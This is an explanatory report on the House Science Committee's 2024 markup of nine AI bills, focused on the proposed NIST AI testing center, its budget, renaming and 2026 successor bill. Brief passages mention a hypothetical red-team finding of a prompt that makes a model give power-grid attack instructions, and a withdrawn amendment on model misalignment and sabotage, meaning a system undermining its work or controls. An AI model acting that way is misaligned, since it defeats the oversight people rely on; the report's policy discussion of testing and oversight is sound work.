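# The House Science Committee's September 2024 markup of AI bills and the proposed NIST AI center

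## What the committee considered and how it voted

On 11 September 2024, the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology approved nine bills on artificial intelligence. One would have written into law a federal center for testing advanced AI systems and studying their risks. Another would have made permanent a shared pool of computing power, data and software for researchers. The other seven were narrower and dealt mostly with education, training and technical guidance. None became law in that Congress, but most were reintroduced in the next.

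The 11 September meeting was a markup, a session at which committee members debate and amend bills and vote on whether to send them to the full House. The committee ordered nine bills reported, which means that it recommended them to the House. House leaders may then schedule votes on the bills but are not required to. For a bill to become law, the Senate must also pass it and the president must sign it.

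Congress authorizes and funds programs through separate laws. An authorization creates or continues a program and may set a spending level for it. An appropriation, which other committees write, provides the money. The Science Committee writes authorizations, so a program may get nothing even if the committee's bill names a figure, as the bill on the testing center did ($10 million a year). A bill can also give an agency a job with no new money, which is how Vince Fong, a California Republican, described his bill on AI education.

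Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, chaired the committee. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, also co-chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, which the Speaker and the Minority Leader had set up that February. His co-chair, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and former committee member, led two of the nine bills. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, co-led the bill on small businesses and made the morning's sharpest complaint, which was about the testing center's budget.

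### Two programs without a law behind them

The nine bills gave work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not police the companies that use them. NSF pays for research and education, much of it at universities. Each agency was already running an AI program that Congress had never established by statute.

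The Biden administration announced NIST's AI Safety Institute in 2023 to assess the risks of AI and write guidance on reducing them, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills*. By the time of the markup, the institute was working with a consortium of more than 200 companies and organizations on tasks from President Biden's executive order on AI, including guidance on red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Congress had given the institute $10 million for fiscal year 2024 but had not authorized it. An appropriation alone is enough to pay staff, but it leaves the institute's mission, name and survival largely to whoever runs the executive branch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and a year later, FedScoop reported, Congress had still not authorized it.

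NSF's program, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), began in January 2024. *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024), a summary of the markup by the law firm DLA Piper, traces the pilot to the same executive order. Axios described a two-year trial that would offer researchers computing power, data, software and training. The pilot was meant to let people outside the largest companies do AI research they could not otherwise afford.

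### The nine bills

Every bill had one lead sponsor from each party.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9197, Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act | Mike Collins (R-GA), Haley Stevens (D-MI) | NIST | Write guidance to help small businesses use AI |
| H.R. 9194, Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Yadira Caraveo (D-CO), Rich McCormick (R-GA) | NIST | Support voluntary standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA |
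| H.R. 9211, LIFT AI Act | Tom Kean (R-NJ), Gabe Amo (D-RI) | NSF | Fund research on teaching AI literacy in schools |
| H.R. 9215, Workforce for AI Trust Act | Zoe Lofgren (D-CA), Frank Lucas (R-OK) | NSF, NIST | Train people from several disciplines to build and assess trustworthy AI |
| H.R. 9402, NSF AI Education Act | Vince Fong (R-CA), Andrea Salinas (D-OR) | NSF | Award scholarships and set up AI centers at community colleges and technical schools |
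| H.R. 9403, Expanding AI Voices Act | Valerie Foushee (D-NC), Frank Lucas (R-OK) | NSF | Build AI research capacity at colleges with few resources |
| H.R. 5077, CREATE AI Act | Anna Eshoo (D-CA), Michael McCaul (R-TX) | NSF | Establish the NAIRR in law |
| H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Jay Obernolte (R-CA), Ted Lieu (D-CA) | NIST | Establish the AI Safety Institute in law under a new name |
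| H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act | Jim Baird (R-IN), Ted Lieu (D-CA) | NIST | Catalog and assess ways of describing AI systems |

A tenth bill, on using AI against extreme weather, was on the published agenda, but the committee did not take it up.

The nucleic acid bill differs from the others in that its text mentions AI only once, as DLA Piper noted. (The committee's announcements used "Screening" where the official title has "Standards".) Biotechnology companies make DNA and RNA to order, and a customer could order a sequence that helps to make a weapon. Screening means checking both the order and the customer before filling it. Caraveo, who is a doctor, told the committee that synthetic sequences can yield medicines or threats to national security, and that the problem would grow as AI got better at designing complex ones. Under the bill, NIST would do measurement research and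 convene a consortium to develop best practices and technical standards. McCormick, also a physician, said the consortium would include companies, universities, nonprofits and customers. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, strongly endorsed the idea. Its *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) says such standards would help stop terrorists and criminals from buying AI-designed DNA. The standards would have been voluntary, though, so they would have covered only the suppliers that chose to adopt them.

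H.R. 9466 addressed AI developers' lack of a common way to describe what they have built. Lucas compared the bill's solution to the nutrition label on food. In prepared remarks published by the House Science Committee, he said the bill would create a standard way to share information about how a system was made, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what risks it carries. NIST would assess the practices that companies and universities already use and publish guidelines based on them. Baird stressed that the bill gave NIST no new funding or regulatory power and that the guidelines would have no force of law.

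Lucas had made the same point about the whole package when he opened the meeting, saying, "They don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements." His description matches the texts, which fund research, training and education and call only for voluntary standards. Five days before the markup, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, had written to Lucas and Lofgren in support of all the bills except the one on nucleic acids.

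Lofgren agreed that the package did not regulate AI. Speaking on Baird's bill, she said that it was not a regulatory measure "at this point", but that some regulation might become necessary and NIST's expertise would have to inform it. She had spoken earlier of the standards and regulations needed to govern AI. She also regretted that some state legislators were rushing ahead without this kind of groundwork. Both leaders backed the bills, which did not require them to settle whether regulation should follow. Lucas presented voluntary standards as a way to help American business without burdening it, while Lofgren also saw them as preparation for rules that Congress might one day write.

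### Ninety minutes of voice votes

*Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) provides a transcript of the session, which reads as though members had reached their agreements beforehand. Lofgren said at the start that members had worked to reach bipartisan consensus on every bill and amendment, and that nobody needed to use their full five minutes of speaking time. As the last bill came up, she noted that the committee had begun at 10:00 with nine bills and ten amendments and that it was now 11:30.

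Democrats offered all ten amendments. The committee adopted nine, and no member spoke against any of them. Most slightly broadened a bill's scope. Emilia Sykes of Ohio amended the small-business bill to include a NIST network that advises small manufacturers. Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon added teacher training on bias, ethics and privacy to the LIFT AI Act, and AI competitions and hackathons to the education bill. Foushee, standing in for Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, added historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions to the places where NSF should focus its scholarship outreach. Sean Casten of Illinois added labor organizations as partners in two bills. The largest amendment was Lofgren's substitute for the CREATE AI Act, which replaced the bill's whole text. Bonamici then added technical corrections that the White House science office had requested.

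Stevens offered the tenth amendment, which would have struck the testing center's $10 million spending level, because she thought that level was far too low. She withdrew the amendment after explaining it. Nobody offered an amendment to the workforce bill that Lucas and Lofgren had written together. The committee reported six bills with amendments and three (H.R. 9194, 9215 and 9466) without amendments, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024).

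The committee made every decision by voice vote, in which the chair asks those in favor to say aye and those opposed to say nay, then announces which side has it. The clerk does not record names or a count. A member who doubts the result can ask for a recorded vote, but nobody did at this markup. Any opponents therefore either did not object strongly enough to demand a count or held back out of politeness, and the results do not show how many members had doubts.

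All sixteen members who spoke had a bill or amendment of their own on the agenda, so the transcript contains nothing from members without a stake in the package. The reservations that became public came from supporters. Lofgren criticized the funding and the new name in the center bill but said she would vote for it. In a joint announcement the House Science Committee released afterwards, she said that not every bill had been perfect.

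### What became of the package

DLA Piper warned within the week that the bills faced an uncertain future because Congress was about to leave for the election campaign. The most likely remaining route was to include some provisions in a larger bill that had to pass before the end of the year, such as the annual defense authorization or a spending package.

None of the nine bills was enacted before the two-year Congress ended in January 2025, when all unfinished bills died. The committee's status pages for the two most prominent, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), and *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023), list the September markup as the last action. The Senate's version of the CREATE AI Act went slightly further. Its Commerce Committee approved the bill in July and formally reported it on 17 December 2024, the last entry in Congress Docket's bill tracker timeline, *CREATE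 AI Act of 2024*. Members introduced more than 100 AI bills in that Congress, The Hill reported, and most of them failed.

Sponsors reintroduced at least seven of the nine bills in the next Congress under new numbers, and the House has passed two of them. Collins's small-business bill passed on 23 February 2026 as the *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* (2026). Salinas took over Caraveo's role on the nucleic acid bill and reintroduced it with McCormick in April 2025. The House passed it in July 2026 (House Science Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*).

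The other five went back to the same committee, now chaired by Brian Babin, for a markup on 25 June 2026, this time with recorded votes. By the committee's tally, the CREATE AI Act and the successor to the center bill each passed 29–0, the NSF AI Education Act 33–0, the Workforce for AI Trust Act 35–0 and the LIFT AI Act 34–1. These results make it more plausible that there was little opposition to the bills as a whole in 2024, when the committee used voice votes.

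In 2026 the committee rejected two ideas that it had passed in 2024 without an audible objection. The 2024 education bill had included up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools. In 2026 Salinas had to propose them as an amendment, and the committee voted it down. Foushee also failed in her attempt to write into law the NSF program that H.R. 9403 would have expanded, although Lucas had co-sponsored that bill two years earlier. Some members may have disliked both ideas all along, or the changes in administration and membership may have turned the committee against them. Without a tally from 2024, there is no way to tell. The READ AI Models Act, which closely resembles H.R. 9466, passed 35–0 at the same 2026 session. It would have NIST develop voluntary templates for documenting AI models.

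Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, said that the CREATE AI Act had been ready to pass in the previous Congress. It was no closer to passing by the autumn. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September 2026 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A crowded election calendar may well explain the failure in 2024, but a 29–0 committee vote followed by a summer of waiting suggests that agreement in the Science Committee does little to win time on the floor.

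## The scope of the proposed NIST center

H.R. 9497 dealt more directly with the risks of advanced AI than any other bill in the package. Jay Obernolte introduced it on 9 September 2024, two days before the markup, with Ted Lieu, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren as co-sponsors. The bill, formally the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), would have required NIST to set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, but only if Congress provided the money. The head of NIST, or someone they chose, would have run the center.

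The center's main purpose was to advance the science of measuring how reliable, robust, resilient, secure and safe AI systems are. Measurement is a practical problem because two testers can examine the same model for dangerous abilities and reach different answers if they ask different questions or score the replies differently. The center would also support NIST's existing laboratories and work with companies, standards bodies, civil society groups and other agencies on voluntary standards. It would help state and local governments, universities, businesses and the public understand the problems and possible remedies.

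### Optional tests, required research

The bill had one list of activities that the center "may include" and another of tasks that NIST "shall" carry out. The optional list was the longer and more concrete. It covered:

- evaluating what AI systems can and cannot do, and tracking this over time
- research on common definitions, on how well systems withstand attacks and unexpected inputs, and on testing methods, including red-teaming
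- advice to federal agencies on managing AI risks
- work with international standards bodies and allied governments
- coordination of federal research on AI safety and reliability

Two of the five required tasks concerned risk. NIST had to support research that assesses and reduces AI risks "across several timescales", including demonstrable harms from use and misuse. It also had to assess scenarios in which AI systems could endanger economic or national security. The other three tasks were to borrow computing power, data and software from others, build on existing federal investments, and avoid duplicating the work of NIST's laboratories.

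Testing models was therefore optional. A director could have complied with the law by spending the whole budget on research and scenario studies, without examining any commercial models. That was unlikely, since Obernolte described benchmarks for evaluating advanced systems as part of the center's mission. But a later director with other priorities could have dropped the testing without asking Congress.

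The bill also contained a small drafting error. The required tasks applied when NIST carried out "the activities described in paragraph (6)", but paragraph 6 listed the required tasks, and the activities were in paragraph 5. The committee let its staff make technical corrections after the vote, and they presumably fixed this error.

NIST would also have had to establish a consortium of researchers, federal laboratories, companies and civil society groups to support the center's work, assess members' needs, and recommend ways to fill gaps in the center's research. NIST already had a consortium for the AI Safety Institute, so the bill would mostly have given an existing arrangement a legal basis. NIST would have had to report to Congress on the members' contributions within two years, and on the center's budget, goals and measures of success every year. Staff, consortium members and members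 of the public would have had a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity.

### No power over the companies

The bill kept the center from becoming a regulator. Under four rules of interpretation, the bill gave NIST no new enforcement authority, gave no federal or local agency any regulatory authority, did not require companies to share data, and left existing reporting duties unchanged. A separate clause barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from regulating a company using information it had shared with NIST for the center's work.

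Suppose a developer gives the center early access to a model, and the center's testers find a prompt that makes the model produce working instructions for attacking the software that controls a power grid. The center could tell the developer, study why the safeguards failed, develop a test for the same weakness in other models, and add that test to voluntary guidance. It could also advise federal agencies that use the model on how to limit the danger, and include the attack in its assessment of national security scenarios.

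The center could not delay a model's release, impose a fine or order a developer to fix a flaw found in testing. It also could not demand the training data or records of how customers were using the model. If the developer released the model unchanged, the center could only try to persuade it to fix the flaw. H.R. 9497 had no specific rule on whether the center could publish its findings, so that would presumably have depended on its agreement with the developer and on existing trade secret law.

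An energy regulator that heard about the flaw from the center could not use the developer's information against the developer. It could still act on what it learned elsewhere, such as from a customer's complaint or its own tests, because the clause protected the information but did not give the company immunity. The text does not settle whether the clause protected the finding in this example. The clause covered information "shared by an entity", but the developer shared a model and the government's testers discovered the flaw. A company would argue that the finding came from what it had shared, and the purpose of the clause supports that reading.

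A company that expects its cooperation to be used against it has good reason to withhold its models, and a center that cannot compel access then has nothing to test. But under the clause, officials may learn of a serious danger and be unable to act on it.

The whole section would have expired six years after enactment, and on a plain reading the protection for companies' information would have expired with it. A developer that shared a model late in the fifth year could have been sure of that protection for little more than a year unless Congress renewed the law.

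The limits help explain the range of groups that supported the bill. The House Science Committee listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Scale AI among the bill's endorsers, along with the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Companies could accept voluntary tests, and advocates of stronger safeguards would have gained a government center for AI risk research with a basis in law, at least for six years.

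### Two arguments for the same bill

In the transcript that Hendrix published, Obernolte told the committee that as AI spread through commerce, the United States had to remain the world leader in setting standards for testing it. He called it critical that these standards would be voluntary and based on consensus, and that a large group of interested parties would inform the center's work. On this view, the standards are worth having in themselves. Companies adopt them because they helped write them, and other countries may follow.

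Lofgren said AI was already creating hazards on the roads and posed medium- and long-term risks to the economy and national security, yet "the science that underpins AI safety is in its infancy." Researchers lacked the standards, benchmarks and evaluations to measure an AI system's marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what people could already do without it. Meaningful governance would need those measurements first.

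One strength of her argument is that a rule forbidding models above some level of danger is hard to enforce if nobody can measure the danger. But measurement is never finished, and H.R. 9497 never required anyone to decide whether enough was known to regulate. The required reports had to cover the center's budget and goals and the consortium's contributions, but not whether companies were following the voluntary standards or whether voluntary standards were enough.

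Lofgren's remarks on H.R. 9466 fit this order of steps. She said that some state legislators were rushing ahead and that regulation might be needed later, a prediction Lucas did not make. She named no state, but she had publicly opposed California's SB 1047, which the legislature had passed two weeks earlier. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm. She could object to a state imposing duties before the science was ready and still expect Congress to impose some eventually.

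The committee adopted two amendments to the center bill. One, from Sean Casten, added labor organizations to the groups that would work with the center and join its consortium. He argued that a bill meant to make AI safe had to consider workers and workplaces, and that unions had more than a century of experience with workplace safety. The change was modest, since the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, already belonged to NIST's consortium.

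Haley Stevens's amendment added privacy and confidentiality to the center's areas of focus. She compared AI to a recipe with three ingredients (algorithms, computing power and data) and argued that no amount of testing would help if the data were poor or badly protected. Lofgren gave the more specific reason that generative AI systems can leak data, including sensitive data. The center could measure such leaks, for example by testing whether a model will repeat personal details from its training material.

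### The Senate's larger bill

Six weeks before the House markup, a Senate committee approved its own version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, led the bill. Its official number was S. 4178, although FedScoop gave it as S. 4769.

The Senate bill kept the name AI Safety Institute. According to the sponsors' summary, which the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) reproduced, the institute would develop voluntary standards, performance benchmarks, evaluations and documentation standards. This core work was much the same as in the House, but the surrounding provisions differed. The first title of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024) also covered international cooperation and testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems.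 The bill also defined synthetic content and watermarking, the practice of marking AI-generated material so that others can identify it.

Republican and Democratic staff on the House committee explained the differences between the bills differently to FedScoop. A Republican spokesperson said the House bill was "stripped down" to a center and a consortium. The spokesperson called the Senate bill's testbeds, grand challenge prize and international collaboration extras, and said the House left them out because they were already part of NIST's core work. The House bill did include international collaboration, but only as an optional activity.

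Democratic staff said that the House and Senate bills differed most in how much the center's mission focused on AI safety and misuse. They said the House drafters had benefited from a vision document that the AI Safety Institute had since released, which suggests that the staff saw the House bill as more focused. They expected to settle the remaining differences in conference, where the two chambers negotiate a single text.

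The accounts do not conflict, and the differences they describe would not have been hard to reconcile. Some of the changes would have been clerical. For example, the *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI, noted that the Senate bill required "the Director" to establish the institute without making clear which director, and that elsewhere in the bill the word meant the head of NSF. The chambers never held the conference. The Senate committee formally reported its bill on 18 December 2024, and neither bill went any further.

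### From safety to security

Obernolte tried again on 18 June 2026 with the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363. His first co-sponsors were Valerie Foushee and three Republicans, including Brian Babin, the committee's new chairman. A week later the committee approved the bill 29–0 as one of ten AI bills.

The 2026 markup was less harmonious than it looks from the votes. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend a data center bill to have NIST study the centers' effects on nearby communities. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that she told the committee the majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she offered the amendment, and she did not offer it. Babin replied that he encouraged robust debate but that members should not assume the committee would consider every idea. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds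 Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), a statement her office released afterwards, Rep. Zoe Lofgren welcomed the results but complained that the process had strayed from the committee's usual good faith.

That dispute did not extend to the center bill, though the bill had changed a good deal since 2024. The House Science Committee worked from its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

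| | H.R. 9497 (2024) | H.R. 9363 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Measure and improve AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety | Measure AI risks, including those to national and economic security, and support US leadership |
| Testing models | Optional | Required, with voluntary agreements for developers |
| Classified tests | No provision | Allowed under those agreements |
| Models from adversary countries | No provision | Evaluation required |
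| Outside advice | Standing consortium | Director must seek to consult businesses, academics and nonprofits |
| Shared company information | No agency may use it to regulate the company | Same, and no publication without the company's consent |
| Expiry | After six years | After five years |

The center would focus on AI systems with "national or economic security implications". Its director would have 180 days to define these systems, in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency. Developers could volunteer their systems for tests of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The center would also have to evaluate systems from foreign adversaries, a legal category that includes China and Russia, and compare their abilities with those of American systems. It would have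 to do this without an agreement with the foreign company, so it would presumably rely on models that anyone can download or use.

In the power-grid example, the center could now run the tests in classified form, and its director could send an assessment straight to the National Security Council. But the center still could not make the developer do anything, and other agencies still could not use the company's information to regulate the related activity. The secrecy rules are also stricter than in 2024. The public could not obtain the company's information through a freedom of information request, and the center would need the company's consent to release it. The director could publish the center's own evaluations but would not have to.

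The word "safety" appears in neither the substitute nor the three further amendments that the committee adopted. The text refers instead to security, risk, misuse, reliability and robustness. It also drops labor organizations and privacy, the subjects of the two 2024 amendments, although it lists data leaks among the security threats that the center must address. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* presented the bill as a way to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack while keeping the American lead in AI. Lofgren still supported the bill and, in her opening statement, called it "critical legislation" for measuring the risks of advanced systems.

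Some of the subject remained after the word was dropped. All three adopted amendments came from Democrats, and each added a topic that safety researchers care about. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) from Bill Foster of Illinois added standards for testing AI agents, systems that act on their own to pursue a user's goal. Foushee's added testing that advances interpretability, the effort to understand how a model reaches its outputs. George Whitesides of California added autonomous AI research and development to the risks that the voluntary evaluations may cover, where the center considers this feasible. The concern is that AI systems that can improve AI without human help might advance faster than people can check them.

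Foushee withdrew a broader amendment that, according to the text from the House Science Committee's Democrats, would have added model misalignment and model sabotage to the list of threats. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and sabotage means that it deliberately undermines its assigned work or the controls on it. The amendment would also have had the center examine risks to children and support a "safety-by-design approach" to them. Without it, most of the threats on the list are things people do to a model, such as tampering with it, copying it or tricking it past its safeguards. The center could still study misalignment under its general power to evaluate any relevant system, but would not have to.

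Obernolte has meanwhile moved toward regulation through other legislation. At the time of the June markup, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were working on a draft that would combine a legal basis for the center with rules for the most advanced models and limits on state AI laws. In July he introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set national requirements for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. This resembles the later step that Lofgren foresaw in 2024, but it came before Congress had passed a separate law for the measurement center.

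Lofgren said in June that she hoped the House would take up the committee's bills before this Congress ends in January 2027. The House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 9363 by early December. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee's approval on 25 June as the latest action.

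## The dispute over the center's budget, name and legal footing

The open disagreements over H.R. 9497 were about the center's budget and name. Outside the committee, companies and advocacy groups were pressing Congress to give the existing institute a basis in law.

### The $10 million

Stevens's amendment would have struck the bill's $10 million spending level without replacing it. In the transcript that Hendrix published, she told the committee that Britain had just put more than $100 million into its AI safety institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million. Australia, Singapore, South Korea and several European countries, she said, were preparing to announce funding. She argued that if the United States did not invest, international standard-setting could move abroad. She hinted that "political constraints" outside the committee had kept the figure low. After talks with Lucas and Lofgren,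 she withdrew the amendment to avoid disrupting the agenda.

Lucas defended the $10 million figure, saying it matched what Congress had given the institute for fiscal 2024 and was "more than enough" for the present. NIST had spent $5 million on all its AI work that year, so the bill would give one part of that work twice as much. He said removing the figure would amount to "a blank check", though he was happy to keep discussing the level. Lofgren answered that NIST was already severely short of resources and that Britain was putting ten times as much into its institute as the bill would authorize.

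The foreign figures were totals, not annual budgets. Britain's was the £100 million its government committed in 2023 as initial funding for the taskforce that became its institute. Canada's was 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or about US$7 million a year, less than the $10 million Stevens complained about. In November 2026, the American center's $10 million a year was still about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. By that later measure, Lofgren's "ten times" was roughly right, if a little high.

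Lucas's $5 million figure is harder to accept. By his own account, Congress had given the institute $10 million for fiscal 2024, and NIST's total AI budget cannot be smaller than the budget for one part of it. Either the figure excluded the institute or it counted only money already spent. The second is possible because Congress did not provide the $10 million until March, almost halfway through the fiscal year. Either way, the figure understates NIST's AI budget, so the claim that the bill doubled that budget does not hold.

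The institute had also received more than $10 million by then. FedScoop reported that it got another $10 million in July 2024 as a one-time investment from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. Stevens welcomed the money but told FedScoop that AI safety "requires consistent and sufficient appropriations." Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12% in the same year it first funded the institute, which left little to borrow from other programs.

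"Blank check" was also an exaggeration. Without a figure in the bill, the appropriations committees would still have decided how much to provide, and they could have provided nothing. But Lucas had a reasonable point that a committee that knows a program well should tell the appropriators what it thinks the program needs. Stevens argued that $10 million was too low but never named a better number, so a colleague who wanted a larger but limited budget had no specific figure to support.

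Lucas spoke of $10 million a year for the center. The center was to last six years, but the bill as introduced authorized money only for fiscal 2025. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, also counted a single $10 million. According to a summary of CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), the bill would not have affected direct spending or revenues, and the office did not estimate how or when NIST would spend the authorized money. The bill would also have extended, from 2027 to 2029, NIST's authority to hire people with critical expertise outside the normal process. That could have helped the center compete with AI companies for staff.

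Some of the bill's industry supporters shared Stevens's worry. On the day of the markup, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) wrote to Lucas and Lofgren in support of the bill but called sufficient appropriations critical. It said the money would pay for computing power for testbeds and pilot projects, criteria and metrics for testing models, and partnerships with universities and companies. It also cited Britain's $100 million and argued that the United States, as home to many of the leading AI companies, had to invest if it wanted to lead.

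### The same argument in 2026

Two years later, Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of H.R. 9363, called his own bill's funding for the center "insufficient". The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the 2024 level. Roll Call reports that he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap of 15 "critical technical experts". Babin said he supported higher spending but did not want the authorization to endanger the bill's progress. He promised to work with the sponsors on the amount.

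Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would match the withdrawn amendment's funding level. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would give the center $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts more than normal government limits allow. The draft would also expand the center's role, including by having it certify the independent organizations that audit large AI developers.

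| Period | Amount for the institute or center | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $10 million | Appropriated |
| July 2024 | $10 million | One-time Technology Modernization Fund investment |
| Fiscal 2025 | $10 million | Proposed authorization in H.R. 9497 |
| Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| Fiscal 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | Proposed authorization in H.R. 9363 |
| Per year | $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363 |
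| Fiscal 2027–2029 | $300 million in total | Draft Great American AI Act |

Lucas may still have been right in 2024 despite these later proposals, because he had limited his claim to the present and H.R. 9363 would require model testing that H.R. 9497 left optional. But appropriations stayed at about the level he defended while the center's work grew and the bill's sponsor came to want ten times as much. In November 2026, a month into fiscal 2027, the Associated Press still gave the center's allocation as $10 million a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81 billion across those agencies and names AI among the research fields it supports at NIST and two other science agencies. The recommendation is not binding until Congress enacts it.

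### What to call it

Lofgren also objected that the bill would rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. She conceded that the change might seem cosmetic, since the mission would stay the same. But the institute was already operating under its existing name, and she thought changing it could cause needless confusion at home and abroad.

No Republican gave a reason for the new name at the markup. Lucas's only answer to her was "The chair notes we always work together." The change was probably political, because "AI Safety Institute" was the Biden administration's name and a Republican House would find it easier to vote for "advancement and reliability". The bill's long title still included the word "safety", so the drafters were not avoiding the subject.

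The names caused some confusion even on the day of the markup. SIIA's letter endorsed a "Center for AI Reliability and Safety", which was not in the bill. Casten still referred to the AI Safety Institute when he explained his amendment, and Obernolte called his own bill the "Advancement Center Act". These mix-ups did no harm, but they are the kind of confusion Lofgren had in mind.

The bill did not become law, but the U.S. Department of Commerce still renamed the institute. On 3 June 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

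The duties changed less than that language suggests. CAISI would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for abilities that could threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It would also be the industry's main government contact for testing, a role Biden had already given the institute in an October 2024 national security memorandum.

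CAISI differed most clearly from the earlier institute in its work concerning other countries. The earlier institute had helped form an international network of safety institutes to advance their joint technical work. CAISI was to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models and assess how widely those models were being adopted. It was also to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

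Lofgren's fear of confusion abroad proved only partly justified, because other governments also moved away from the word "safety". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the international network now describes itself in terms of AI measurement, evaluation and science. NIST has reported a joint exercise between the British institute and CAISI, so the American name change did not end their cooperation.

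In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, whereas the center tests existing commercial systems. Some agencies still write "AI". NIST's web page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and links to an assessment published under the name CAISI.

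H.R. 9363, which the committee approved before that order, would introduce another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Lofgren had objected to a law that would change the name, which the executive branch has changed twice without legislation.

### The push for a law before the new president

The campaign to put the institute into law began before the markup. In July 2024 nearly fifty companies, universities and advocacy groups asked the leaders of both committees for such a law. They argued that businesses unable to build their own AI tests needed a public body to convene experts and develop voluntary standards, and that more of those businesses would then adopt AI. On 21 October more than sixty organizations asked the leaders of both chambers for a law before the end of the year, in a letter published by SIIA (2024). The signers included Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Lockheed Martin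 and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as well as Anthropic and Google, which had not signed in July. They wrote that a law would give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role, and that without one the country risked letting others write the rules.

Neither letter mentioned the possibility of a new president. In October, the election was two weeks away, and a coalition that needed votes from both parties had good reason to leave it out. The Center for AI Policy, which signed both letters, was more direct after the election. It pointed out that the Commerce Department had created the institute by an administrative decision and could change its scope or eliminate it the same way.

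Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, written in the weeks after the vote, described the institute as a product of that order and possibly in jeopardy. Obernolte was still "highly confident" that at least part of the bill would move, perhaps inside the annual defense authorization, and Lieu saw "a reasonable shot". Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who had just added his name to the Senate bill, argued that the government could not afford to have every agency hire its own AI experts, but that all of them could draw on a group at NIST.

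Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, doubted it would work. He told NOTUS that Republicans would not sign on to anything that might spend money or could be portrayed as regulation. He also expected little from a law without dedicated funding: "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise."

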